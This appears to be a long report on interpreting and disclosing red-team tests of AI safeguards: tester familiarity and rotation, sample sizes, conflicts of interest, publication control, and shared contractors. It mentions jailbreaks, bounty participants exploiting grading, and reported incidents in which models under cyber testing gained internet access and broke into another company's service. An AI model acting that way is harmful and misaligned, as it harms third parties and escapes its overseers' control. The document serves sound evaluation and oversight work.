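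Giving the familiar and fresh teams equal conditions means matching more than their hours. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluations should disclose, including the system tested, the tools available to it, the methods and resources used, and the checks on the results. The developer can use the same list to decide what the two teams should have in common. The fresh team also needs time to read whatever the familiar team has already read, or the developer will mistake lack of preparation for lack of skill.

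A third group makes it possible to separate access from repetition. In this invented example, the groups are equally skilled and the developer records the share of testers who succeed:

| Group | Earlier rounds | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar team | Several | Inside information | 30% |
| Briefed fresh team | None | Same inside information | 50% |
| Unbriefed fresh team | None | What the public has | 20% |

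The familiar team did 20 points worse than the briefed newcomers, who had the same information, so the earlier rounds have made the safeguards look stronger. The repairs probably lowered the familiar team's success by more than 20 points, because its experience should have helped it. Inside information raised the newcomers' success by 30 points. If a developer published only the familiar team's 30%, the safeguards would look weaker than an ordinary outsider would find them, and readers wouldn't learn that half of all skilled strangers could get in if the design leaked.

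If familiar and fresh teams do equally well, familiarity may still make a difference, because the repairs may have lowered the familiar team's success by as much as its experience raised it. The developer can learn more by comparing the methods that worked for each team. If the fresh team succeeded with methods the familiar team never tried, the safeguards have a gap that the familiar team's result didn't show.

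Skill is the hardest thing to hold equal between the two teams. A developer may have kept the familiar team because it was unusually good, or the fresh team may consist of whoever was available. The cleanest solution is to recruit all the testers before the first round, choose at random who takes part, and use the rest as the fresh team later. The developer must then pay skilled people to wait or risk finding them unavailable in six months.

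A developer that already has a familiar team can instead use an archived version of its system from before the team's first test. Suppose 60% of the familiar team succeeded against the old version and 20% succeed against the new one. The developer then splits a fresh team at random between the two versions, and 50% succeed against the old one and 40% against the new one. The success rate fell by 40 percentage points for the familiar team and by 10 for the fresh team. The 30-point difference is an estimate of how much the repairs work against the familiar team in particular, even though the two teams started with different skill.

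Such estimates need more testers than most developers use. If two of ten familiar testers succeed and six of ten fresh ones do, the difference looks large, but an exact test gives *p* = 0.17, so it could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 60%, a developer needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

testers in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true success rates. This comes to about 20. If the testers work in teams of five whose results have a correlation of 0.5, the survey-statistics correction for shared methods triples the figure to 60.

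With smaller groups, a developer can still learn from individual attacks. If the fresh team finds a serious method that the familiar team missed, the familiar team's testing had a gap, even if the difference between the teams' results isn't statistically significant. Measuring the hours each tester needs for a successful attack also gives more information than counting successes.

### Keeping a team back for the final version

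A cheaper design uses the familiar team throughout development and brings in a fresh team once, to attack the version the developer intends to release. The fresh team serves as a held-out test set. Any serious flaw it finds is one that the earlier testing and repair failed to remove. If it finds nothing, and has the skill and time to match the threat actor, that result is much better evidence than another clean result from the familiar team.

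This design does not measure the effect of familiarity, because the two teams attack different versions. The fresh team will also miss flaws that take long experience to find, so even if it finds nothing, its test doesn't replace the familiar team's work. Its test has to happen just before release, when a delay hurts the developer most. Under that pressure a company may shorten the test, and a new team is weakest when time is short.

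If the developer repairs what a team found and asks it to test again, the team can check the repair, but it now counts as a familiar team. A new claim about what strangers would find would need a different team.

### Separate results and partial rotation

Many exercises already mix new and returning testers, so a developer can report the two groups' results separately without running extra tests, as long as it records who had taken part before, how long each group worked and how many attempts each made. If newcomers succeed more often per hour, the safeguards may be fitted to the returning testers' attacks. The comparison can't confirm this, because nobody assigned people to the groups at random, and returning testers may have harder tasks.

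Partial rotation produces this comparison regularly. Suppose a developer uses twelve testers in each round and replaces the four longest-serving after each one. Each round after the first would then have four newcomers and eight returning testers. No single round would show much, but five such rounds would give 20 results from newcomers to compare with 40 from returning testers. The returning testers also preserve the team's knowledge of the system and of past repairs.

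Newcomers quickly lose their fresh perspective if colleagues teach them the usual methods on the first day, so they should work alone at first, and the developer should record their results from this period separately. If the developer drops its least successful testers, those who remain will be better than average, which may hide the effect of familiarity. The developer can avoid this by replacing testers according to length of service.

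Rotation requires a supply of new testers, and there aren't many. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes a handful of small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that the leading companies now all want to work with. METR is already embedded at Anthropic and has agreed to work with OpenAI. The talks that Reuters describes also included a rule to stop embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. The rule would protect trade secrets but leave even fewer testers available.

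Two developers could each get a fresh team by trading teams between releases, provided they haven't exchanged the teams' findings. Public bounty programmes also bring in newcomers, and Anthropic values them for the number and variety of reports they produce. But participants in Anthropic's own programme missed universal jailbreaks that expert red-teamers found, so they can't replace a skilled fresh team. A developer that can hire only one such team will usually learn most by saving it for the version it plans to release.

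## Do payment, contracts and selection by the developer affect what testers find and publish?

A fresh team that attacks the final version of a system may still depend on the developer for its fee, its access and its right to publish. Freshness and independence are separate qualities, and a team can have either without the other, as these examples show:

| | Developer hasn't seen the team's methods | Developer has seen the team's methods |
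|---|---|---|
| Developer has little influence | A university group with its own grant, testing the system for the first time and free to publish | A government institute with public funding that has tested several earlier models |
| Developer has strong influence | A security firm on its first contract, hoping for a second | A contractor that has earned most of its income from the developer for years |

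Replacing the government institute with the newly hired firm still leaves a reason to doubt a test that finds nothing. The developer may have fitted its safeguards to the institute's methods, but the firm may have stopped early or left a finding out of its report.

Real testers don't always fit into one cell. UK AISI is government-backed, with about £66 million a year in funding, so it doesn't need fees from developers, but it does need their permission to test unreleased models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators who rely on a company's goodwill for future access may feel pressure to avoid findings that could end that access. They propose audits in which outsiders use non-public information to check companies' safety claims, with adversarial testing as a core part of any audit of misuse risks.

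### Who chooses the testers

A developer can affect a red-team result by choosing testers who are likely to find fewer problems. It can also hire several teams and publish only the most favorable result.

In an invented example, each team has a 70% chance of breaking a weak system and a 10% chance of breaking a strong one. If the developer hires one team and publishes whatever happens, a clean result multiplies the odds that the system is weak by 0.3 / 0.9, or a third. If it hires three teams and publishes a clean result whenever it gets at least one, the multiplier is

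(1 − 0.7³) / (1 − 0.1³) ≈ 0.66

Even a weak system would hold out against at least one of the three teams about 66% of the time. The published report could look the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know how many teams the developer hired. Reports often omit this. According to Brundage and colleagues, some companies didn't even name their outside testers as of January 2026. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentioned third-party assessments without saying who did them.

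Selection can also favour sympathetic testers even when nobody asks for a sympathetic result. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression, from informal discussions among people who test AI systems, that knowing OpenAI's employees made it easier to get into the company's access programmes. Researchers without such connections sometimes received no reply, though this may have been because too few staff were handling applications. These impressions are more than two years old, and nobody measured whether the well-connected researchers found fewer problems.

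A developer has a conflict of interest in choosing testers if it wants to fix its product but also plans to publish the results as evidence of safety, because a long list of successful attacks would make the product look less safe. If it only wanted to fix the product, it would have good reason to choose the harshest testers it could find.

### Fees and the hope of further work

The simplest rule is that a tester's fee must not depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, includes this rule in its first standard, AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues support the rule but do not think it is enough, because an auditor may still believe that future contracts depend on favourable findings.

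In a hypothetical example, a contractor earns $50,000 for a test and expects another $300,000 of work if the developer keeps it on. The contractor thinks a harsh report would lower its chance of being kept on from 80% to 60%. The harsh report would then cost it $60,000 in expected income, more than the fee for the test.

Concern for its reputation should instead push the contractor to find and report flaws. If it reports a clean result and the public breaks the system a week later, other customers may stop trusting it. But this incentive is weaker when there are few customers and most of them would prefer clean results.

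Auditors in other fields often limit how much they earn from any one client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. If every client paid the same amount, a firm would need at least ten clients to meet the 10% limit, or seven to meet the 15% limit. Few companies build frontier AI, so Brundage and colleagues suggest the limit may have to be higher. Evaluators could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

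The rule against paying by results suits audits better than attacks. Bounty programmes such as Anthropic's pay testers for successful jailbreaks, which removes any financial reason to hold back but gives testers a reason to exaggerate or, as in Anthropic's first programme, to exploit the grading. The developer also usually decides which reports earn a prize. Even so, a failure to break the system is less suspect when testers would have been paid for succeeding than when they hoped to be rehired.

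Selling other services to the same client creates a further conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for the company. The firm was therefore auditing work it had helped to design. A red team would have the same problem if it advised a developer on a filter and then tested that filter. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between the two kinds of work, and the same principle would apply to embedded evaluators from consulting companies.

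Individual testers can have a financial stake too, since many experts in frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people. The proposal would therefore bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which 76 experts rated 27 ways to reduce the risks of advanced models. One was to have outside firms assess and red-team a developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities. Between 63% and 83% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that this would be effective. In their comments, however, several feared conflicts of interest or thought that the evaluations could become "rubber stamps". Some also questioned whether outside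 firms had enough expertise, particularly in chemical and biological weapons.

Uuk and colleagues asked participants to rate each measure under ideal conditions, in which the law required it, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. A test that a developer arranges voluntarily may meet none of those conditions, so the high ratings are weaker evidence about such tests. The comments are also hard to weigh, because the researchers, who prepared the summaries with some help from an AI model, wrote "several" or "multiple" experts without giving numbers. Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey, and just 7.9% of those who did worked in industry.

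### Pressure to stop, and limits on what to test

A developer that sets the deadline and scope can influence the result without editing the report. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let organisations meet a commitment in form but not in substance. They want auditors to be able to widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected.

Red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* described more direct pressure. One, who worked for an outsourcing firm, said that by the fifth day of testing his boss had hinted that they should let the "blue team" (the defenders) win to avoid a lot of trouble later.

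Another outsourced red-teamer tested weather-prediction software. His team got the system to produce fake disaster reports, and managers at first thought these might help promote the product on social media. The team also found a weakness in the system's basic design that the defenders, known as the blue team, could not fix. The managers eventually ordered the attacks to stop, and the tester said they "want the blue team to win."

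The timing of red-teaming helps explain these reactions. Eleven participants said red-teaming took place after the software had been built, when fixing a fundamental flaw could be expensive and delay the release. Differences in status may add to the pressure. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced a defending team of seventeen senior engineers.

Organisations can also narrow a test by supplying its content. One outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. A clean result would be evidence that the chatbot avoids those terms, but almost no evidence about harms the list's compilers hadn't considered.

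These accounts come from interviews with only 17 people in China, two of whom were outsourced red-teamers. The researchers found some participants through other participants, didn't hear the managers' side, and didn't measure how much the pressure changed the results. The interviews are good evidence that managers sometimes interfere with a test, but they don't show how often this happens or whether it happens at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

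### Confidentiality and control over publication

A contract may let the developer keep a flaw out of the published report, even when testers are free to find it. In the earlier example, the skilled team had a 90% chance (*q*₁) of breaking a weak system and a 10% chance (*q*₀) of breaking a strong one, so when it failed, the odds that the system was weak fell to a ninth of their previous value.

Now suppose that the developer withholds half of all successful attacks. If *s* is the share that it publishes, the absence of any published success multiplies the odds by

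(1 − *s* × *q*₁) / (1 − *s* × *q*₀)

With *s* = 0.5, this is 0.55 / 0.95, or about 0.58. The testers are just as skilled and worked just as hard, but readers have learned much less from them.

The 50% figure is invented, and readers usually can't estimate the real one. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that outsiders rarely see the terms on scope, access and publication. OpenAI has published excerpts from the agreements it uses for testing before release, so readers can check some of the terms.

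Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report that explained a working jailbreak would help attackers. Companies should also be able to correct factual errors before publication. The proposal would let them respond to draft findings at fixed points and put their objections on record. Another safeguard is for an outsider to read the full document and judge the cuts. METR did this with one company's safety document and could then state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. METR also criticized Anthropic's risk report, which shows that evaluators with privileged access can publish unwelcome conclusions.

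Testers without a contract also face restrictions. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, and other researchers feared lawsuits if they published. Longpre and colleagues thought this encouraged people to study milder problems. An outsider who takes no money from a developer may therefore avoid testing the most serious attacks.

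In *Organization Matters*, academic red-teamers described reporting their findings directly to regulators, which industry red-teamers largely avoided. A regulator can then learn about a flaw that the public report leaves out. This is useful when full publication would be dangerous, but it doesn't help other readers interpret a report that lists no flaws.

### Evidence from drug trials, audits and bank security

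Medicine has the best statistics on what happens when a company pays for tests of its own product. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

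The sponsored studies didn't look worse on standard measures of quality, and more of them had adequate blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. So readers couldn't have identified the problem by looking for careless methods. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less with their results, which is a good reason to read a red team's findings as well as the developer's summary of them.

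The review shows that the source of funding can predict results even when the methods look sound, but it doesn't prove that money caused the whole difference. Companies may sponsor trials of treatments that are more likely to work, or choose a weak treatment for comparison. The 27% also can't be applied to red-teaming, where a favourable result means that testers failed to find something.

Research on financial auditors gives less support for simply replacing testers. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality accounts when an audit firm had been with a client for two or three years than when it had been there for four to eight, and no decline after nine years or more. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in an auditor's first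 three years with a client, but found no evidence that it was more likely after a long relationship.

New auditors may miss things because they don't yet know the business. But companies in trouble may change auditors more often, which would make new auditors look worse than they are. Italy provides a better test because it has long required listed companies to change audit firms at least every nine years, whether or not anything is wrong. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a forced change than in later years.

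Another Italian study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016), found that auditors were more conservative in their last three-year term, when the client could no longer reappoint them. This suggests that the hope of further work affects auditors' judgement. As a compromise, a developer could give a red team a fixed number of rounds with no possibility of renewal. By the last round, the team would know the system well and would not be hoping for another contract.

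Favourable findings about long auditor tenure don't apply directly to red-teaming. The usual concern about long-serving auditors is that they have grown too close to their clients. With a long-serving red team, another concern is that the developer has fitted its safeguards to the team's methods, which studies of auditors don't measure.

European rules for financial companies address the independence of testers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, certain financial companies must undergo a realistic attack on their live systems at least once every three years. Significant banks must use external testers. Other companies may use their own staff if the supervisor approves and they avoid conflicts of interest, but they must bring in outsiders for every third test. The company also gives the supervisor a summary of the findings and its repair plans, so it doesn't fully control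 who learns about the findings.

External testers must meet requirements on reputation, expertise and insurance, but the rules let a bank hire the same outside firm each time. That firm's methods would then become as familiar as those of the bank's own staff. The rules also reflect only what lawmakers thought was prudent, so they aren't evidence that outside testers find more.

### When several developers share a contractor

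Few organisations specialise in testing frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that these organisations employed a few hundred people full-time for this work, including 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. When several developers rely on the same organisation, a single mistake by its testers can affect the results for all of those developers.

Irregular runs simulations that test AI models' ability to carry out and resist cyberattacks. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* reports that Meta blames Irregular for an error that gave a Meta model internet access during a test. The model then broke into another company's service. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed similar incidents in tests involving Irregular. Irregular says these incidents and one involving a Google model were all the same issue,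 according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

The incidents show that four developers' tests can share a flaw. A reader who saw Irregular's name in four system cards might take the results as independent confirmation of its methods, when they could all depend on the same set-up. The tests concerned the models' hacking ability, so the incidents aren't evidence about whether a chatbot's safeguards would stop a criminal.

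Suppose each test set-up has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. The chance that four developers are all wrong is about 6 in a million if each uses a different set-up, and 5% if they share one. Sharing also lowers the chance that at least one developer has a faulty test, from about 19% to 5%. But if the shared set-up fails, no developer has a result from a different set-up that could expose the error.

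A shared contractor can also spread a warning quickly. Irregular told all four companies about the problem in late July, so each could investigate. The public found out more slowly. Anthropic disclosed its incidents at the end of July and OpenAI followed on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Meta confirmed its own that week, and Google did so in September.

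In early August, a journalist asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any companies besides the three then known. A spokesperson cited a continuing investigation and declined to give further details (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said that it had already told Google by then. Someone who judged the contractor's record from public reports that week would therefore have missed one of the four affected companies known today.

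Public funding may remove a financial conflict of interest, but public bodies can still make mistakes with test environments. OpenAI's 4 August update also described an incident at UK AISI, which noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation.

Sharing a contractor also leaves developers with fewer teams whose methods they don't already know. Each developer that can record the contractor's attacks learns how it works, so a firm that has tested four developers' systems may be familiar to all four. Because the firm must keep each client's secrets from the others, developers have another reason to insist on strict confidentiality.

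### Changing who pays

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay evaluators without charging the company being tested. Insurers could pay, and would have a strong interest in accurate results because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Regulators could distribute money from a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. Customers in sectors such as healthcare could also contribute. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options because there is little evidence about how well they work, but they call for progress towards an alternative to company payment by the end of 2026.

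Several of its contributors work for evaluation organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became standard. Their account of the pressure on evaluators may still be right, since they have experienced it themselves, but they have an interest in the remedy.

Stricter independence rules could make the shortage of testers worse. Other professions impose cooling-off periods before someone can move between an auditor and a company it audits. In AI, a long cooling-off period would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. One proposal would let recent employees of AI companies work on a narrow technical part of an audit, but not lead it. The EU's code of practice also allows for the shortage by requiring independent evaluators only if a company can find qualified ones.

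An oversight body could check evaluators by having a second team repeat some of their work with the same access. For a red-team test, both teams would have to attack the same version of the system, without fixes for anything the first team found. If neither team found problems, and the developer had never seen the second team's methods and had no say in hiring it, the result would be much harder to attribute to the developer's familiarity with the testers' methods or the testers' dependence on the developer.

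None of the payment schemes would remove the developer's control over access. A team funded by a levy would no longer need the developer's money, but as long as testing is voluntary, it would still need the developer's permission to attack a model before release.

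## What should a report say about its red-teamers?

The developer decides who may attack an unreleased model and usually writes the public account of the test, so readers can judge the testers only from that account. Legislators, government institutes, an industry body and several groups of researchers have set out what developers should disclose. They ask most often about the testers' skills, less often about their number, and hardly ever about their earlier work with the developer.

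### Laws and government guidelines

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the only law among the main documents. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much third-party evaluators took part. It doesn't have to give the evaluators' number, skills or history with the company.

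The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Companies that sign send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) found that the code's third draft required this report to cover the evaluators' expertise, background and resources. The draft also seemed to require outside testers to be checked for conflicts of interest, but companies didn't have to include the outcome in the report. Under the final version, companies attach any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why they chose those evaluators. The public may see only a summary of what the AI Office receives.

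In its voluntary draft guideline on misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers who red-team their safeguards to document the team's composition and expertise for each exercise, along with the time, resources and access it had. They should also summarise how far the team succeeded and how the team itself interprets the outcome. The team's interpretation is valuable because testers may know, for example, that they were close to a breakthrough when their time ran out. The institute also tells developers to consider a team's independence and incentives when choosing it, but does not list either among the things to document.

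The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* and the accompanying template of questions for developers are voluntary. In its summary of the principles, the institute recommends that developers state which threat actors they have in mind and use third parties to gather or assess the evidence, but it doesn't list any facts to report about the red-teamers. Staufer and colleagues, who scored guidance from the institute without naming the document, credited it with covering who the evaluators are, but not their access or possible conflicts of interest.

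### Proposals from industry and researchers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides information from biological safety tests into three tiers: one for the public, one for trusted networks such as government agencies and other developers, and one for the few parties who need it to deal with the risk. The Forum puts "participant profiles" in the public tier. For red-teaming and other tests with human participants, it wants reports to cover their expertise in biology and their training or experience with the system being tested. It doesn't mention the number of participants, their skill at getting past safeguards, or their earlier work with the developer.

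Staufer and colleagues give the most detailed list of questions about testers. They reviewed 25 papers, interviewed people who work on evaluations, and proposed "audit cards", a standard set of facts about how a test came about. A developer could publish these separately or add them to its system card. The checklist covers how many evaluators there were, how much time they spent, what they knew, and how familiar they were with the technology. It also includes how the developer recruited and paid them, whether it had paid them before, and whether they signed non-disclosure agreements.

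*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological knowledge. People take part in these tests as graders or as a comparison group for the model, so the checklist covers who the graders were, how often they agreed, and how the developer recruited the comparison group and got its members to do their best. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on studies of whether AI improves people's performance. The checklist doesn't cover red-teamers, though McCaslin and colleagues believe that reporting on red-teaming raises many of the same issues as reporting on benchmarks.

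GovAI's proposed standard for safeguards against biological misuse, which has not gone through formal peer review, would have developers report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they do. Developers would report separately for each major way they offer the model, because its safeguards can differ between platforms. The proposal's summary doesn't mention testers, but how easily someone can bypass a safeguard depends on who is trying. Companies could therefore meet such a standard and still publish figures that readers can't compare.

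| Document | Status | Number of testers or time spent | Skill | Earlier work with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | Only the extent of outside involvement | No | No |
| EU code of practice (third draft) | Voluntary, but supports a binding law | Resources | Expertise and background | Conflict checks, with no duty to report them |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute | Voluntary draft guideline | Team composition and time | Expertise | Not in the list to document |
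| AI Security Institute | Voluntary recommendations | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Industry recommendation | No | Biology, and experience with the system | No |
| Staufer and colleagues | Researchers' proposal | Both | Expertise, experience and training | Past payment and other relationships |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Researchers' proposal | Graders and comparison groups only | Graders and comparison groups only | Not in the checklist |
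| GovAI | Researchers' proposal | Not in the summary | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |

Staufer and colleagues also scored a broader set of 21 laws, norms and company policies in early 2025. According to their table, 11 required or recommended reporting who the evaluators were. Eight required or recommended reporting on the integrity of the process, such as selection and conflicts of interest, and only two on access and resources. A document got no credit for calling an issue important without asking anyone to report on it. But the scores are yes or no, so a brief recommendation counts as much as a detailed requirement.

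### The reason missing from the guidelines

Staufer and colleagues ask about past payment and other relationships because these can bias the testers. But a team with no conflicts of interest could still be attacking filters that the developer trained on the team's earlier reports.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute comes close to making this point. For tests of what a model can do, it tells developers to avoid overlap between training and test data, and to measure any that remains. The equivalent for red-teaming would be to avoid testing safeguards with the attacks used to build them, and to report how much the two sets of attacks overlap. The institute's red-teaming recommendations don't include this, and neither do the Frontier Model Forum's tiers or the audit-card checklist.

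The Forum asks how much experience participants have with the system. That answer alone could mislead readers, who might assume that more experience is better. To interpret a clean result, readers also need to know whether participants gained that experience in earlier rounds for the same developer.

### Eleven facts to report

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), an overview of a group working on how to compare biological evaluations across organisations, distinguishes what an evaluation tests from what its findings can establish. The same distinction is useful for deciding what to disclose about testers. Each field in this list is worth reporting because a reader can draw a conclusion from it:

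| Field | What to report | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many the developer invited, how many were active, and the rule for "active" | How high the success rate among similar people could still be |
| Hours | Total hours, and hours per active tester | How persistent an attacker the result covers |
| Recruitment | Open call, invitation or contract, and every team that tested this version | Whether the developer could have picked weak testers or published the best of several results |
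| Attacking skill | Relevant experience, and how the developer checked it | How skilled an attacker the result covers |
| Subject knowledge | Relevant fields and languages | Whether testers could ask the right questions and recognise a dangerous answer |
| Earlier rounds | How many, and when | How well the testers knew the developer's systems |
| Use of earlier findings | Whether the developer used these testers' reports to build the safeguards | Whether the result covers methods the developer had never seen |
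| Pay | Who paid, and whether by fee, hour or bonus | Whether testers had a reason to stop early or exaggerate |
| Publication rights | Whether testers may publish, and what the developer may remove | Whether "no flaws reported" means "no flaws found" |
| Access | The version, the active safeguards and any inside information | Whether an outsider would have found the task harder |
| Results by group | Successes, attempts and hours for each kind of tester, with a definition of success | Whether the overall result hides a difference between groups |

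Some of these are easy to fill in badly. For attacking skill, a developer might write "experienced red-teamers", which is only the testers' or the developer's opinion. It would be more informative to give each tester a short trial against an older system with known weaknesses, and report how many found one. If eight out of ten do, the reader has a rough estimate of *q*₁, the chance that such a tester breaks a weak system. The testers must not have attacked the trial system before, or returning testers will look more skilled than they are.

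A report should also specify which subjects its red-teamers know, because the relevant subject isn't always technical. CDT, a US digital rights nonprofit, asked the U.S. AI Safety Institute to make clear that domain experts can come from the social sciences (CDT, 2025). A test of safeguards against fraud, for instance, might need someone who has studied how fraudsters win their victims' trust.

A report should say separately how many earlier rounds its red-teamers took part in and what the developer did with their findings, because one doesn't determine the other. A team might have tested a developer's image generator three times without the developer using any of those reports to protect its chatbot. Another might have taken part only once, a month before the final test, but supplied half of the examples used to train the chatbot's filters.

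Dates can make it easier to check whether the developer used a team's earlier findings. If the developer last changed its safeguards on 1 March and first heard from a team on 10 March, that team's reports can't have shaped the safeguards. The developer may still have learned similar methods from someone else, so it should also say whether it searched its records for the attacks that the new team used. If it doesn't know whether it used a team's earlier findings, it can write "unknown", and a cautious reader will assume that it did.

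When it covers publication rights, the report can state whether the testers have released their own account. SecureBio, for example, lists publishing independent reports among its principles, for results that are suitable for the public. A reader can compare the testers' account with the developer's and see what the developer left out.

The hours matter most to a developer that follows Clymer and colleagues in using red-teaming to estimate how much effort attackers would need. Such a developer could not use a result that left out the hours. A report should give hours for active testers only, and separately for each group, since an average could combine one person's month of work with twenty people's single afternoons.

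A report should also give the test date, the exact version tested, and the conditions that would make the result out of date. Staufer and colleagues call these conditions "obsolescence criteria". For example, a developer could state that the result no longer applies once it retrains the filters or gives the model web access. Otherwise someone who reads the system card a year later may apply the result to a product the testers never saw.

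### The same test described twice

Suppose a developer has built an assistant with safeguards against fraud, and publishes this (invented) statement:

> External experts tested the assistant's safeguards before release. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguards are weak might assume the red team was skilled and used methods new to the developer. In the earlier example, such a team's failure divided the odds of weakness by nine, so this reader would lower their estimate to 10%.

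Here is the same test with the fields filled in:

> We invited 40 people to test the version we released. Of these, 24 were active, meaning they spent at least five hours on attacks. They spent 456 hours in total. No other outside team tested this version. We invited the returning testers directly and found the others through an open call. We counted people as professional attackers if they had broken another company's safeguards in paid work. The fraud specialists had each investigated fraud for at least three years. Testers used the finished product, with account bans switched off and no inside information. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about fraud, and we defined a universal jailbreak as a method that worked on all ten. Two investigators from outside the company judged the answers. We paid everyone by the hour, with a bonus for each question answered. Testers may publish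 their findings after 90 days. We have removed only the details of their attacks.

| Group | Active testers | Hours each | Earlier rounds with us | Earlier findings used in these safeguards | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning professional attackers | 9 | 40 | 2 | Yes | 2 of 10 questions |
| New professional attackers | 3 | 8 | 0 | None to use | 7 of 10 questions |
| New fraud specialists with no attacking experience | 12 | 6 | 0 | None to use | 1 of 10 questions |

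The short statement was true, but the full version supports a much weaker conclusion. Returning testers put in 360 of the 456 hours, and the developer had used their earlier attacks to build the safeguards. Only three skilled testers had new methods. They had eight hours each, and one of them got answers to seven questions.

The upper bound on the success rate changes too. If the developer had said only that 40 people took part and none succeeded, a reader could have calculated a 95% upper bound of about 7%. The 24 active testers give a bound of 12%. Only three testers were skilled strangers, the group the reader is probably most worried about. The bound for that group is 63%, and even that applies only to people who stop after eight hours.

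To update the 50% estimate, the reader needs to guess each group's chance of success against weak and strong safeguards:

| Group | Chance against weak safeguards | Chance against strong safeguards | Effect of failure on the odds of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning professionals | 30% | 10% | × 0.78 |
| New professionals, eight hours | 30% | 5% | × 0.74 |
| Fraud specialists | 5% | 2% | × 0.97 |

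If the groups' results are otherwise unrelated, the three failures multiply the odds that the safeguards are weak by about 0.56, which lowers the chance from 50% to about 36%, compared with 10% for the reader of the short statement. The percentages in the table are guesses, and another reader might choose different ones, but the short statement gave no basis for choosing any. The near miss by one of the new professionals should make the reader more worried, but the calculation leaves it out.

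Filling in the fields can also help a developer. Suppose another company's test had 20 new professional attackers who worked for 40 hours each, and none succeeded. The upper bound for skilled strangers would be 14% instead of 63%. Both companies could truthfully publish the same two-sentence statement, and readers could not tell which test was better. The company with the stronger evidence therefore has good reason to publish the details. Once most companies with strong evidence do so, readers can reasonably suspect that the others are hiding weak evidence. At present, an omission may only mean that nobody thought to include the information.

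### Testers' privacy and safety

Some testers won't want their names in a system card. Someone who knows how to get dangerous biological advice out of a chatbot might attract people who want that advice. Others may worry that AI companies won't hire them if they have a record of embarrassing another one.

None of the eleven fields requires a person's name. Staufer and colleagues suggest anonymising and aggregating information about evaluators' backgrounds, and a table like the one in the invented disclosure does both. Naming organisations helps readers see when several developers have relied on the same contractor. An organisation can usually agree in its contract to be named without identifying its staff.

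Grouping works less well when the groups are small. If a report says that one tester was a Korean-speaking virologist who used to work for a particular institute, colleagues could easily identify that person. Reporting each characteristic separately for the whole team would help protect testers' identities, but it can hide what readers most need to know.

In the invented example, 12 of the 24 active testers were professional attackers and 15 were new to the developer. If the report gave only these totals, anywhere from 3 to 12 testers could have been both. The upper bound on the success rate of skilled strangers could then be anywhere from 22% (with 12 such testers) to 63% (with 3).

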